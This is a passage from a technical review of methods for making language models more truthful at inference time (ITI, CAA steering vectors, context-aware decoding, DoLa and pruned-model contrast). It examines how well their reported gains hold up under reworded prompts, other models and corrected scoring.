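ITI depends on its direction representing truth in general, not some feature of TruthfulQA. Li, Patel and colleagues tested it on questions they had not used to find the direction, but these came from the same benchmark and had the same style of true and false answers. One reader of the announcement thought that much of the gain came from ITI making the model write like a careful person who hesitates to make claims without good evidence. That style would suit TruthfulQA whether or not the model contains a general truth direction. The same reader estimated that the judge had misclassified perhaps 10% to 20% of the answers.

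The paper's best evidence that the method works beyond TruthfulQA comes from three other benchmarks, on which Li, Patel and colleagues used the heads and directions from TruthfulQA. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These benchmarks used multiple choice, and the same direction raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA by only about three points. The larger gain of 12 or 13 points on TruthfulQA was measured in a different format, so it isn't directly comparable. The results suggest that some of the effect carries over, though they come from one small base model.

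Steering with a fixed vector also relies on the same push suiting every question. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises CAA for ignoring how much of the desired behaviour the model already shows, and ITI's formula has the same limitation. *Steering When Necessary* argues that ITI may turn correct answers into wrong ones for this reason. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effect of steering vectors in general varies greatly between inputs. A vector can therefore improve the average result while having no effect or doing harm on many questions.

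The choice of heads also rests on the assumption that if a probe can read truth from a head, changing that head will change the answer. Results on TruthfulQA give this some support. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) learned a direction from 200 questions and used it to steer Qwen2-7B on the other 617. Moving from the strongest push away from truth to the strongest toward it changed the result by 9.1 percentage points, while a random direction changed it by less than one. Part of that range comes from making the model worse, so the gain over an unsteered model is presumably smaller. The learned direction also had a larger effect than random ones in five other models.

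The assumption has failed on other tasks. *COMPASS* (2026) steered the heads that best revealed whether an answer to a maths problem was correct, and accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 40.8% to 23.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8% to 30.6% for Qwen3-4B. Choosing heads by their effect on the next-token logits instead gave consistent improvements. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering alone could make models follow a formatting rule, such as writing in lowercase, when the prompt did not include the rule. Ordinary prompting worked better than every steering method tested on all three models.

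Wang and Veitch examined the choice of heads in ITI's original setting, Alpaca on TruthfulQA. With ITI's own vectors, the 16 heads with the most accurate probes did much better than random sets of 16, which often had no noticeable effect. But when Wang and Veitch used training to search for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the chosen ones. Both kinds of set came close to the result of fine-tuning the output matrices of all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

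These trained edits are much more flexible than ITI's, because their strength varies with the text and the training optimises them directly for truthful answers. They may teach the model a new way of answering instead of bringing out something it already represents. The experiment's success with random heads therefore doesn't apply to ITI, which worked less well with random heads. Still, it makes a successful edit weak evidence that the model represents truth in the edited heads.

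## Does rewording the prompt undo the effect?

Rewording a prompt can change a score for three reasons, and papers tend to call all of them prompt sensitivity. The unmodified model may answer differently, as GPT-3 did when Lin and colleagues varied its prompt. A contrastive method may use a second prompt or a document for one side of its contrast, so changing that text changes what the method subtracts. With steering, the vector stays the same but the new wording changes the model's internal state, so adding the vector may have a different effect.

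Variation in the unmodified model's results across prompt wordings doesn't count against a decoding method. But few experiments test the unmodified model under every wording, so some of the most striking results are hard to interpret.

### Steering vectors under changed prompts

*FaithSteer-BENCH* tests steering the way a company might use it, with a strength that someone chooses once and then leaves alone whatever users type. Every question has two possible answers, and the score is the average probability that the model gives to the target answer. The benchmark's team chose each method's strength on separate calibration questions and then changed the prompt in five ways:

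- They added text that gave the model a role, such as taking part in an evaluation by an AI governance body.
- They relabelled the options from A and B to 1 and 2.
- They added a rule for the model to follow, before and after the question.
- They translated the question into Chinese.
- They encoded the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and told the model to read it in that form.

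They also rebuilt the vectors from 10% of the training data without changing the prompt. The table gives the scores on a hallucination task.

| Model | Method | Unsteered, original prompt | Steered, original prompt | Vector from 10% of data | Role text | New labels | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | CAA | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ITI | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
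| Llama-2-13B-Chat | CAA | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | ITI | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAA | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ITI | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-7B | CAA | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-7B | ITI | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

The largest losses are on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where ITI's score falls from 0.83 to 0.68 with either role text or new labels, and to 0.48 with Base64. The scores hardly change on Qwen2.5-7B, but steering had added only 0.05 or 0.06 there, so rewording had little gain to undo. Some changes improve the score. On a second task, about refusing requests, role text raised ITI's score on Llama-2-13B-Chat from 0.75 to 0.88.

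The Llama-2-7B-Chat figures are doubtful, however. In the benchmark's full results, all 15 numbers for this model on the original hallucination prompts are identical to its numbers on a different task, about accepting correction, which looks like a copying error. Such an error would also explain why another steering method, based on principal component analysis, scores 0.36 on the original prompts but between 0.60 and 0.70 with role text, new labels, the added rule or the smaller training set. Four such different changes are unlikely to all nearly double a score. On the other three models, vectors built from 10% of the data score within 0.05 of the full ones, so the 10% column is probably a better estimate of Llama-2-7B-Chat's scores on the original prompts. Compared with that column, CAA loses 0.02 with role text and gains 0.03 with new labels, while ITI loses 0.11 with each.

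On the other three models, role text and new labels lower the score by at most 0.05. This could still be a large part of the effect, because steering had added only 0.05 to 0.14. The benchmark doesn't include unsteered scores for the changed prompts, so the size of the loss is unknown. For example, role text lowers CAA's score on Gemma-7B from 0.80 to 0.75. If it also lowers the unsteered score from 0.66 to 0.61, CAA's effect is still 0.14, but if the unsteered score stays at 0.66, the effect shrinks by more than a third, to 0.09.

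The benchmark's own measure, retention, has the same gap. It divides the score under the changed prompt by the score under the original one, and a method passes if it keeps at least 80% under the worst change. With Base64, every score on both tasks lies between 0.46 and 0.51, which is about what guessing would give. Most likely, these models could not decode the questions, so steering had no informed answer to change. If encoding reduces every score to 0.50, any method that scored above 0.625 on the original prompts must fail, so retention penalises methods that worked well. The only method to pass on the refusal task was CAA on Gemma-7B, whose score fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

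Measurements inside the model support this reading. For ITI on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the score on refusal questions fell to chance with Base64, yet the shift in the internal state became more consistent from one question to the next. Its average cosine similarity to the mean shift rose from 0.60 to 0.91. The vector was still moving the internal state consistently, but this no longer helped the model pick the target answer.

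Translation is probably a fairer test than Base64, since the scores stay above chance. On the refusal task, scores fell by between 0.04 and 0.10 for seven of the eight combinations of model and method when the vector came from English examples and the question was in Chinese. Here too, the unsteered model may account for some of the drop. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that, for steering in general, vectors often kept working under new prompts, but reasonable changes to the prompt made them fail for several behaviours. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts.

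There are two further reasons not to treat the benchmark as a direct test of truthfulness methods. First, its version of ITI adds a probe's direction to the output of a single layer, whereas the original shifts selected heads and worked best with the difference between means. Second, it is unclear whether the target in the hallucination task is the true answer or the invented one. The task comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who defined the target behaviour as hallucination, and unsteered Llama-2-13B-Chat scores 0.53, close to the 0.54 they measured for invented answers. The target may therefore be the invented answer, in which case the table shows how well a push toward hallucination survives a new prompt, and a push toward truth could behave differently.

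### Building the vector from different prompts

Wording can also matter earlier, when researchers collect the activations used to build a vector. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built CAA vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt. The types differed in whether the prompt already contained the answer, whether it began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. The researchers covered 36 behaviours, mostly personality traits, political and ethical attitudes and potentially dangerous tendencies. They built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 questions, always in the same plain format.

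On average, vectors from all seven prompt types raised the logit of the target answer relative to its opposite, and no type was clearly the best. But the vectors often pointed in quite different directions. For the same behaviour and examples, the cosine similarity between vectors from two prompt types ranged from 0.07, which is almost perpendicular, to 0.86. Chance differences between samples can't explain this, because two vectors of the same type had a similarity above 0.99 when each was built from at least 200 examples. Several directions may therefore promote the same answer, so a researcher who finds one that works has not necessarily found the model's only representation of the behaviour.

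The effect varied a good deal between questions. Steering moved the logits the wrong way on about a third of them, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. This does not necessarily change the answer, because the target answer may still have the higher logit. Braun and colleagues found that the behaviour mattered much more than the type of prompt, and that two measurements on the training examples predicted which behaviours would be easy to steer.

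The first is how well the examples agree on a direction. CAA averages the differences between paired activations, and the average summarises them well only if they are alike. Suppose an internal state has just two numbers, and two training pairs give differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average, (1, 0), has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each, so the vector leaves out most of what changed in either pair. If the differences were (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the average would be the same, but the similarity would be 0.98. Greater agreement predicted larger effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

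The other measurement is how cleanly the two sets of activations separate along the line between their averages. When the sets overlap, many examples of the unwanted behaviour already lie on the "wanted" side, and moving further along the line doesn't reliably change the behaviour. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) suggests that such behaviours have non-linear representations, which a single direction approximates badly. Both measurements need only the training data, so one could make them before using a truth vector. The experiments cover one model and multiple-choice questions, and none changed the prompt at test time. They are therefore stronger evidence that steering is unreliable from question to question than that rewording the prompt undoes it.

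### Does the signal for truth depend on the wording?

A steering vector for truth relies on the model's internal state separating true from false statements in much the same way however they are worded. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), using ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took true and false statements from four datasets, including TruthfulQA, and altered them with typos, stray punctuation, unusual (Yoda-style) word order, negation, or translation into French and Spanish. For each altered dataset, they trained new probes and measured how well these separated true from false. They also measured the text's perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for the model to predict, to estimate how much it differed from the model's training data.

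For nearly every model and dataset, probes separated true from false less well as perplexity rose. On the simplest dataset, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an almost perfect score of at least 0.96, where 0.5 is chance, and the score fell as perplexity increased. It fell just as steeply on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their normal form. Translation hurt the probes more than its perplexity would suggest. Negation did not hurt the non-linear probe, which can use curved boundaries.

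Haller and colleagues trained a separate probe for each dataset, so this tests the model's internal state rather than whether an old probe transfers to new text. A truth vector built from clean text would presumably do no better on altered text than a new probe trained for it. But the size of the problem is unclear. For what appears to be the same combination of model, probe and exam questions, they report a slope of −1.76 in one place and −0.53 in another, so their ranking of datasets and models deserves little weight. More importantly, they did not test ordinary paraphrases, because it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning and still look unfamiliar to the model. They acknowledge that some of their changes, such as punctuation noise, are unlikely in normal use. A typo may also damage the name or number that makes a statement true.

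*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) offers some evidence that paraphrases do less damage. The researchers measured how Llama-3-8B's internal state changed when they replaced one prompt with a reworded version of another, then checked whether that change predicted the state under the second prompt's original wording. It did so almost as well as a change learned from the original wording, except in the earliest layers, and steering usually acts on later ones. However, the test used emotional stories rather than true and false statements, and in LLaVA, a model that also takes images, only the deeper layers showed the same stability.

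Length and position seem to matter more. ITI finds its directions at the last token of a short question and answer, whereas people have long conversations with models. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements into conversations with Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. Probes trained on single statements still worked on short conversations that ended with a false statement. They performed very poorly when a little unrelated small talk followed it, and training them on short conversations instead did not help.

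Ending every conversation with the same phrase, which asked the model to consider whether the conversation contained a lie, fixed much of the problem. Probes trained on short conversations then did far better on long ones, though accuracy between short formats fell slightly. A control phrase that asked the model to count letters also helped, but less, so some of the benefit came just from making all the prompts end alike. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before testing. A real detector judging a single conversation couldn't do this, so it would probably be less accurate.

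Small talk makes the signal harder to read, but a conversation about the topic can reverse it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They included prompts that told the model to give opposite answers, so that the probe could not succeed just by detecting which answer the model was about to give. Then they had the model process a scripted conversation in which an assistant made increasingly odd claims about chakras and finally described itself as a god. After that, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones for questions about the conversation's subject, while its scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly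 presented it as fiction.

This matters for steering because a fixed vector keeps pushing in the direction that meant "true" when someone built it. If a conversation has reversed that direction for a topic, the vector could push the model towards false answers on it. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. They used extreme role-play, so this may not happen in ordinary use. Still, together with the results on small talk, their finding suggests that earlier conversation is a greater risk to steering than a rephrased question. For single questions, the losses from rewording look modest, and none of these experiments cleanly separates them from losses in the model's own performance.

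### Methods that depend on a document

The evidence is better for methods that make a model follow a document, because researchers also measured the unmodified model under the same conditions. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four instruction-tuned models to follow the passage in the prompt, using questions whose passages contradicted what the models had learned. They then tried the same questions with no passage and with a distractor, which is a passage on a related subject that does not answer the question. For a question about who won the 1994 college basketball championship, the distractor named the 1996 winner.

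The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one, first without steering and then with a difference-between-means vector. The expected answer is the one in the passage for the contradicting-passage column, and the original answer for the other two columns.

| Model | Contradicting passage | No passage | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
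| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

Steering helped in the situation it was built for and made little difference without a passage, but with a distractor it removed between almost half and nearly all of the correct answers. The other four steering methods that Goyal and Daumé tried also lost accuracy on every model. These losses occurred even though the training examples included questions without a passage, to protect what the models already knew. However, exact matching doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a reply that the passage lacks the answer, which would be reasonable from a model steered to rely on the passage.

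Context-aware decoding, which contrasts predictions made with and without the document, has a milder form of the problem. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) compared it with ordinary sampling on six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It raised the average score by 7.8 points when passages contradicted what the models had learned, but lowered it by 2.1 points when passages agreed with the facts, or by 7.7 at twice the strength. On HotpotQA, where up to eight irrelevant paragraphs accompany the two useful ones, the score fell from 63.5 to 60.8.

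Context-aware decoding can therefore do harm even when the passage is good. If the model can already answer correctly without the passage, the passage barely changes that answer's probability, so the contrast does little to raise it. In one example, the passage stated that the United States won Olympic gold in ice hockey in 1960 and 1980. Llama-3.1-8B answered "1960" with ordinary sampling, but with context-aware decoding it replied that the answer was not provided. Across the ordinary passages, the method failed on 7.1% of the questions that sampling answered correctly. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' complaint that the method is sensitive to its supporting text, although the effect depends on how the text relates to the model's knowledge as well as on the text's quality.

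Rewording the instruction had a much smaller effect. Lee and colleagues propose a method that uses two contrasting prompts, one that tells the model to ignore the passage and one that contains another question's passage. They tested it under their standard instruction and a stricter one, which told the model to follow the passage even when it contradicted the model's own knowledge. Each cell shows the score with ordinary sampling, then with the method.

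| Instruction | NQ-Swap | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.9 → 64.9 | 63.6 → 70.0 |
| Strict | 60.3 → 66.8 | 64.8 → 72.1 |

The stricter wording helped the unmodified models, and the method still added 6.5 points on NQ-Swap (down from 8.0) and 7.3 on FaithEval (up from 6.4). Rephrasing the prompt that the method subtracts changed its overall average by no more than 0.1 points, while replacing it with one that left out the instruction about the passage lowered the average by 0.6 points. The results therefore depend somewhat on the content of the subtracted prompt but hardly at all on its exact phrasing. The passages in both benchmarks are false, so these are not gains in truthfulness.

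*Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) also tests a method under different prompts, in this case one that uses the model's attention to favour words from the passage. It reports higher scores than greedy decoding under every prompt template tried, with LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B on two question-answering datasets. Both results come from people testing their own methods, but they made the right comparison, and neither found that rewording the prompt undid the gain.

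### The missing test for DoLa

No published experiment seems to have reworded the same questions and compared DoLa with greedy decoding under each wording. In the closest one, Chuang and colleagues found that the best fixed layer for the simpler version of DoLa differed between two samples of maths problems, but they changed the problems, not the wording.

Such a test would not be difficult. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar one on diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of an answer in any order. The researchers ran several decoding methods on GSM8K's maths problems with eight almost identical prompt templates. Accuracy varied much more for methods that fill in several words at once than for the others. This result can't be carried over to DoLa, which writes one token at a time, but it shows that small changes to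 a template can affect one decoding method more than another.

It is unclear from DoLa's design whether rewording the prompt would undo its effect. Both of its distributions come from the same prompt, so there is no second text to word badly. But rewording can change which tokens pass the cut-off, which early layer DoLa selects and how far that layer's prediction is from the final one. The prompt in the original experiments may also have contributed to the gains, because it suggested "I have no comment" as a reply, and much of DoLa's improvement on LLaMA-33B came from fewer refusals. Without that suggestion, greedy decoding would probably refuse less often, leaving DoLa less to gain.

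## Does layer contrast work on models other than the first LLaMA?

The main tests of DoLa used only the first LLaMA family. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models with 6.9 to 72 billion parameters, from seven families if Llama 1, 2 and 3 count separately. These tests used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA and the news passages in FACTOR. They left out open-ended answers because OpenAI no longer offers the kind of GPT-3 judge used in the original tests.

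For each model, they first tried four buckets of layers with the cut-off α at its usual 0.1, then tried six values of α from 0 to 0.9 with the best bucket. The table gives the percentage score without DoLa, then with it, using the settings that gave the best MC1 or FACTOR accuracy. They seem to have chosen these settings on the same questions used for the reported scores, which should favour DoLa.

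| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR (news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
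| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only LLaMA-7B and Pythia gain more than a point on TruthfulQA, and only LLaMA-7B does so on FACTOR. Pythia's gain is doubtful evidence of better factual accuracy because it comes from setting α to 0, which removes the cut-off. Without the cut-off, Pythia's FACTOR accuracy falls to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four continuations.

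The 17-point loss on Qwen 2 72B comes from choosing α to improve MC1, which led to a value of 0.5. At the usual 0.1, MC2 is 60%, a loss of only about three points. MC2 can also rise without a real improvement. On Llama 2 7B, an α of 0.9 gives an MC2 of 51%, well above the unmodified model, but MC1 falls to 24%. A few scores for unmodified models differ between two of the paper's tables, most of all for Qwen 2 7B, whose MC2 is 58% in one and 49% in the other. The lower set of scores matches a DoLa run on the same model on all three TruthfulQA measures, so it is probably a copying error.

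Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used DoLa as a baseline in *LayerCake* and got similar results on TruthfulQA. On Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, DoLa lowered MC1 by 0.5 to 5 points, and its effect on MC2 ranged from −0.8 to +3.8 points. On FACTOR's expert passages it lowered scores by 11 to 23 points, far more than Da Silva and colleagues found on news. *LayerCake* reports MC2 scores for the unmodified models that are about 15 points higher than Da Silva and colleagues' scores for models of the same name. The two studies must therefore have scored answers differently, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

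### Scores that reward long answers

Even on LLaMA-7B, the gain in MC2 fell to 11 points when Da Silva and colleagues restored the softmax step that the original multiple-choice scores had left out. They also worked out why the omission matters.

A ready-made answer's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. These are never above zero, so an extra token can never raise the total. DoLa's contrast score, log p − log q, becomes a log-probability only after normalisation with softmax. Before that, it is positive whenever the final layer gives a token a higher probability (p) than the early layer does (q). Adding up the raw scores can therefore raise an answer's total with every extra token, whether or not the answer is true.

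In an invented example, one answer has two tokens and another has six. Every token in both answers is twice as probable in the final layer as in the early one, so its contrast score is log 2, or 0.69. At each step, one rival token also passes the cut-off, with the same probability in both layers and so a score of 0. Softmax then gives the answer's token a probability of 2/3 each time.

| Answer | Sum of raw scores | Share of the total, raw | Probability after softmax | Share of the total, after softmax |
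|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 1.39 | 6% | 44% | 84% |
| Six tokens | 4.16 | 94% | 9% | 16% |

The long answer gets 94% of the total without the softmax and 16% with it, even though the evidence for each token is the same. If the long answer is the true one, leaving out the softmax adds 78 points to MC2 for this question. Normal scoring is also biased, because it favours short answers. But the unmodified model and the method can only be meaningfully compared if both are scored by the same rule.

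Da Silva and colleagues confirmed the effect with a control that uses no early layer. They took the final layer's logits, shifted them so that the smallest was zero, added 20 to each and skipped the softmax. These changes serve only to give every token a bonus. LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose from 40.6% to 61.5%, compared with 61.8% for DoLa scored without softmax. The bonus raised MC2 on all ten models, including the eight on which properly scored DoLa had little or no effect. TruthfulQA's true answers must therefore be long often enough that favouring longer answers raises the score.

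The cut-off causes a further problem in multiple-choice tests. When a model writes its own answer, it can choose another token in place of one below the cut-off. In a ready-made answer the token has to stay, and Chuang and colleagues give it a score of −1000, so one surprising word can give the whole answer a very low score. With softmax and the published α of 0.1, Da Silva and colleagues measured an MC2 of only 44% on LLaMA-7B, and an MC1 slightly below the unmodified model's. Setting α to 0 raised MC2 to 52.0%. Chuang and colleagues reported 52.2% with softmax, which suggests that their original multiple-choice runs may not have used the cut-off.

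### When the early layer has nothing to subtract

DoLa relies on an early layer already favouring a plausible wrong answer, with the right answer gaining probability later. Da Silva and colleagues checked this by applying the vocabulary head to every layer and tracking the probabilities of the correct answer, the incorrect answer and the model's top token on TruthfulQA. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect tokens both stayed low through most of the layers, then began to rise at the same layer. This suggests that there is no layer at which the wrong answer has gained probability and the right one has not.

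DoLa's formula shows what happens on either side of that rise. As before, p is the final layer's distribution and q is the early layer's. V is the model's vocabulary size.

**Before the rise, q is nearly flat.** If every token has the same early probability, 1/V, the score of a kept token is log p(x) + log V. The second term is the same for all tokens, so the ranking does not change, and greedy decoding produces the same text as it would without DoLa. Softmax gives each kept token its original probability, rescaled so that the kept ones add up to 1.

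After the rise, q may be proportional to p, with q(x) = c · p(x) for every kept token. Each token then scores −log c, so softmax gives them all equal probabilities, regardless of their probabilities in the final layer. In practice the proportion is never exact, so tiny differences between the layers determine which token ranks highest.

The example of Washington State's capital illustrates both. The final layer again gives Seattle a probability of 0.50 and Olympia 0.30. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the same as the first LLaMA's.

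| Early layer | Early probability of Seattle | Early probability of Olympia | Ratios | Olympia after contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1 and 6 | 86% |
| Flat | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 16,000 and 9,600 | 38% |
| Proportional to the final layer | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2 and 2 | 50% |

Only the first row corrects the error. The flat case also explains how the scoring error could produce such large gains. Without softmax, the constant log V stays in the total and adds about 10.4 per token when V is 32,000. A flat early layer, which can't improve an answer, then adds more to the scores of longer answers.

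Several of Da Silva and colleagues' results look like the flat case. With α at 0, properly scored DoLa changed MC2 by no more than 0.05 percentage points on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo. With α at 0.1, changing the bucket of layers that DoLa could subtract moved these models' MC2 by at most 0.3 points. Other results look more like the proportional case. Moving the bucket from the first quarter of the layers to the last quarter lowered FACTOR accuracy from 81% to 62% on Qwen 2 72B and from 82% to 71% on Llama 2 70B. These drops would make sense if the later layers of those models already rank tokens much as the final layer does.

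In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the flatness directly, using the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's predictions on 1,000 TriviaQA prompts. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and log V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. This model has 128,256 tokens, so its maximum is 11.76. Average entropy was 1.37 at the final layer and 11.75 at the early layer that DoLa subtracts, so the early prediction is almost perfectly flat. On average, fewer than one of the final layer's 25 most probable tokens was also in the early layer's top 25.

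DoLa's rule for choosing a layer contributes to the problem, because the layer that differs most from a confident final prediction tends to be one that favours no particular token. Yu and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA the rule kept choosing the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when the bucket covered layers 16 to 31 and layer 0 when it covered layers 0 to 15. The rule is meant to adapt its choice to each token, but on this model it effectively used a fixed layer.

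The shared rise cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Da Silva and colleagues describe it in all the models they plotted, apparently including LLaMA-7B and Pythia, on which DoLa did raise the scores. Two tokens can also start to rise at the same layer but at different speeds, which would still leave something to contrast. How late and how suddenly the rise comes may matter more than whether it is shared.

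It is also unclear why models differ. Da Silva and colleagues suspected the cause was a second stage of training, common in recent models, that uses better data and smaller updates. But in saved versions of OLMo, they found the late rise after 100 billion tokens of training, long before that stage. They also found no pattern when they compared numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design features. The one clear exception was Gemma 2 9B, which was trained partly to imitate a larger model and gave its top token a probability of nearly 1 even in early layers.

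### Subtracting a pruned copy

Yu and colleagues propose keeping the contrast but replacing the early layer's prediction with one made by skipping a few of the same model's middle layers. The last layers still run, so this prediction is sharp but less accurate than the full model's. On the TriviaQA prompts, it had an entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of the full model's top 25 tokens.

They choose the layers to skip in three steps:

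1. Find the half of the layers whose removal does least damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text.
2. Remove each of these on its own and measure how far MC1 falls on TruthfulQA validation questions.
3. Skip the few layers that caused the largest falls (three to eight for the 8-billion-parameter model).

The method prunes a copy of the model so that it still writes fluently but gets more facts wrong. The score is log p(full) − λ log p(pruned), with the usual cut-off of 0.1. The best intervention strength λ was 1.0 to 1.5 on TruthfulQA but only 0.1 to 0.3 on the other question-answering tasks. Running the full and pruned models side by side makes the method slightly faster than DoLa (33.7 tokens per second against 30.8), though slower than greedy decoding (35.8).

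Each cell below gives the percentage score for the unmodified model, DoLa and the pruned contrast. All three models are instruction-tuned.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.6 / 38.7 / 42.8 | 58.6 / 56.7 / 61.7 | 67.0 / 67.3 / 67.5 | 77.2 / 78.2 / 81.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0 / 33.2 / 36.1 | 52.1 / 51.7 / 56.4 | 52.3 / 52.3 / 53.4 | 66.0 / 66.4 / 70.6 |
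| Mistral-7B | 47.1 / 44.3 / 48.1 | 65.1 / 63.6 / 60.4 | 65.6 / 65.5 / 66.6 | 51.6 / 50.5 / 54.1 |

The pruned copy does better than the early layer almost everywhere, which supports the diagnosis. But the gains on TriviaQA, the plainest test of factual recall here, are about one point or less. The larger gains are on maths problems and on the benchmark that Yu and colleagues used to choose the layers. They tuned the settings for each benchmark, but most of the gains remained when they fixed λ at 0.2 and chose the layers using TruthfulQA alone. On GSM8K, for example, the 3-billion-parameter Llama still gained 3.5 points.

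The most striking result is in open-ended answers, where the combined score on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 37.3% to 79.0%. This gain should be discounted heavily because explained refusals could score as well as correct answers. With the pruned contrast, the model often gave the reply suggested in the prompt, "I have no comment", and added a short reason, and the judges marked such answers as both truthful and informative. The paper does not report how many there were.

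### Studies that find gains on newer models

Some later results are positive. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, report that DoLa raised MC2 from 47.5% to 57.7% on Gemma-7B, from 48.0% to 56.3% on Mistral-7B and from 49.1% to 57.4% on Llama 3.1 8B. MC1 rose by four or five points on each model. Da Silva and colleagues found almost no effect on similar models, including the same Mistral model.

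The scoring may explain the disagreement. Sakai and colleagues write that they follow DoLa's original evaluation protocol, and the published TruthfulQA scores under that protocol were computed without the softmax. Their other results also fit this explanation. They propose three new rules for choosing the early layer based on attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens. One rule picks the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, another picks the layer with the most spread-out attention, and the third picks the layer with the most concentrated attention. On Mistral-7B, DoLa and all three rules gave an MC2 of 56.3% or 56.4%, even though some of them subtracted layers in the lower half of the model and others subtracted layers in the upper half. On Llama 3.1 8B, all four scores were within 0.1 points of each other.

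The eight-point gain is hard to attribute to the layers because it doesn't depend on which layer is subtracted. A constant bonus per token would produce a gain like this, but the match is not perfect. For the same Mistral model, Da Silva and colleagues measured 48.2% with softmax and 62.8% without it, and 56.3% lies between the two. The choice of layer does matter on LLaMA-7B, where DoLa selected layer 16 in more than 80% of cases and scored 56.5%, while the rule based on concentrated attention selected mostly among layers 22 to 30 and scored 62.8%.

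Sakai and colleagues, like Da Silva and colleagues, found that DoLa makes little difference to Mistral and Llama 3 models on FACTOR's news passages. They also tested the Wikipedia passages, which Da Silva and colleagues did not, and found that DoLa raised accuracy by 2.8 points on Gemma-7B, 4.0 on Mistral-7B and 3.5 on Llama 3.1 8B. These gains are better evidence for DoLa, since leaving out the softmax made little difference to LLaMA-7B's FACTOR score on news. But all four ways of choosing a layer again gave nearly the same accuracy on Mistral and Llama 3.1, so a length effect remains possible. On Gemma-2-2B, DoLa lowered accuracy by 12 points on Wikipedia and 21 on news. All these tests are multiple choice, so refusals can't have affected the results, but they don't measure whether DoLa makes a model write more truthful answers.

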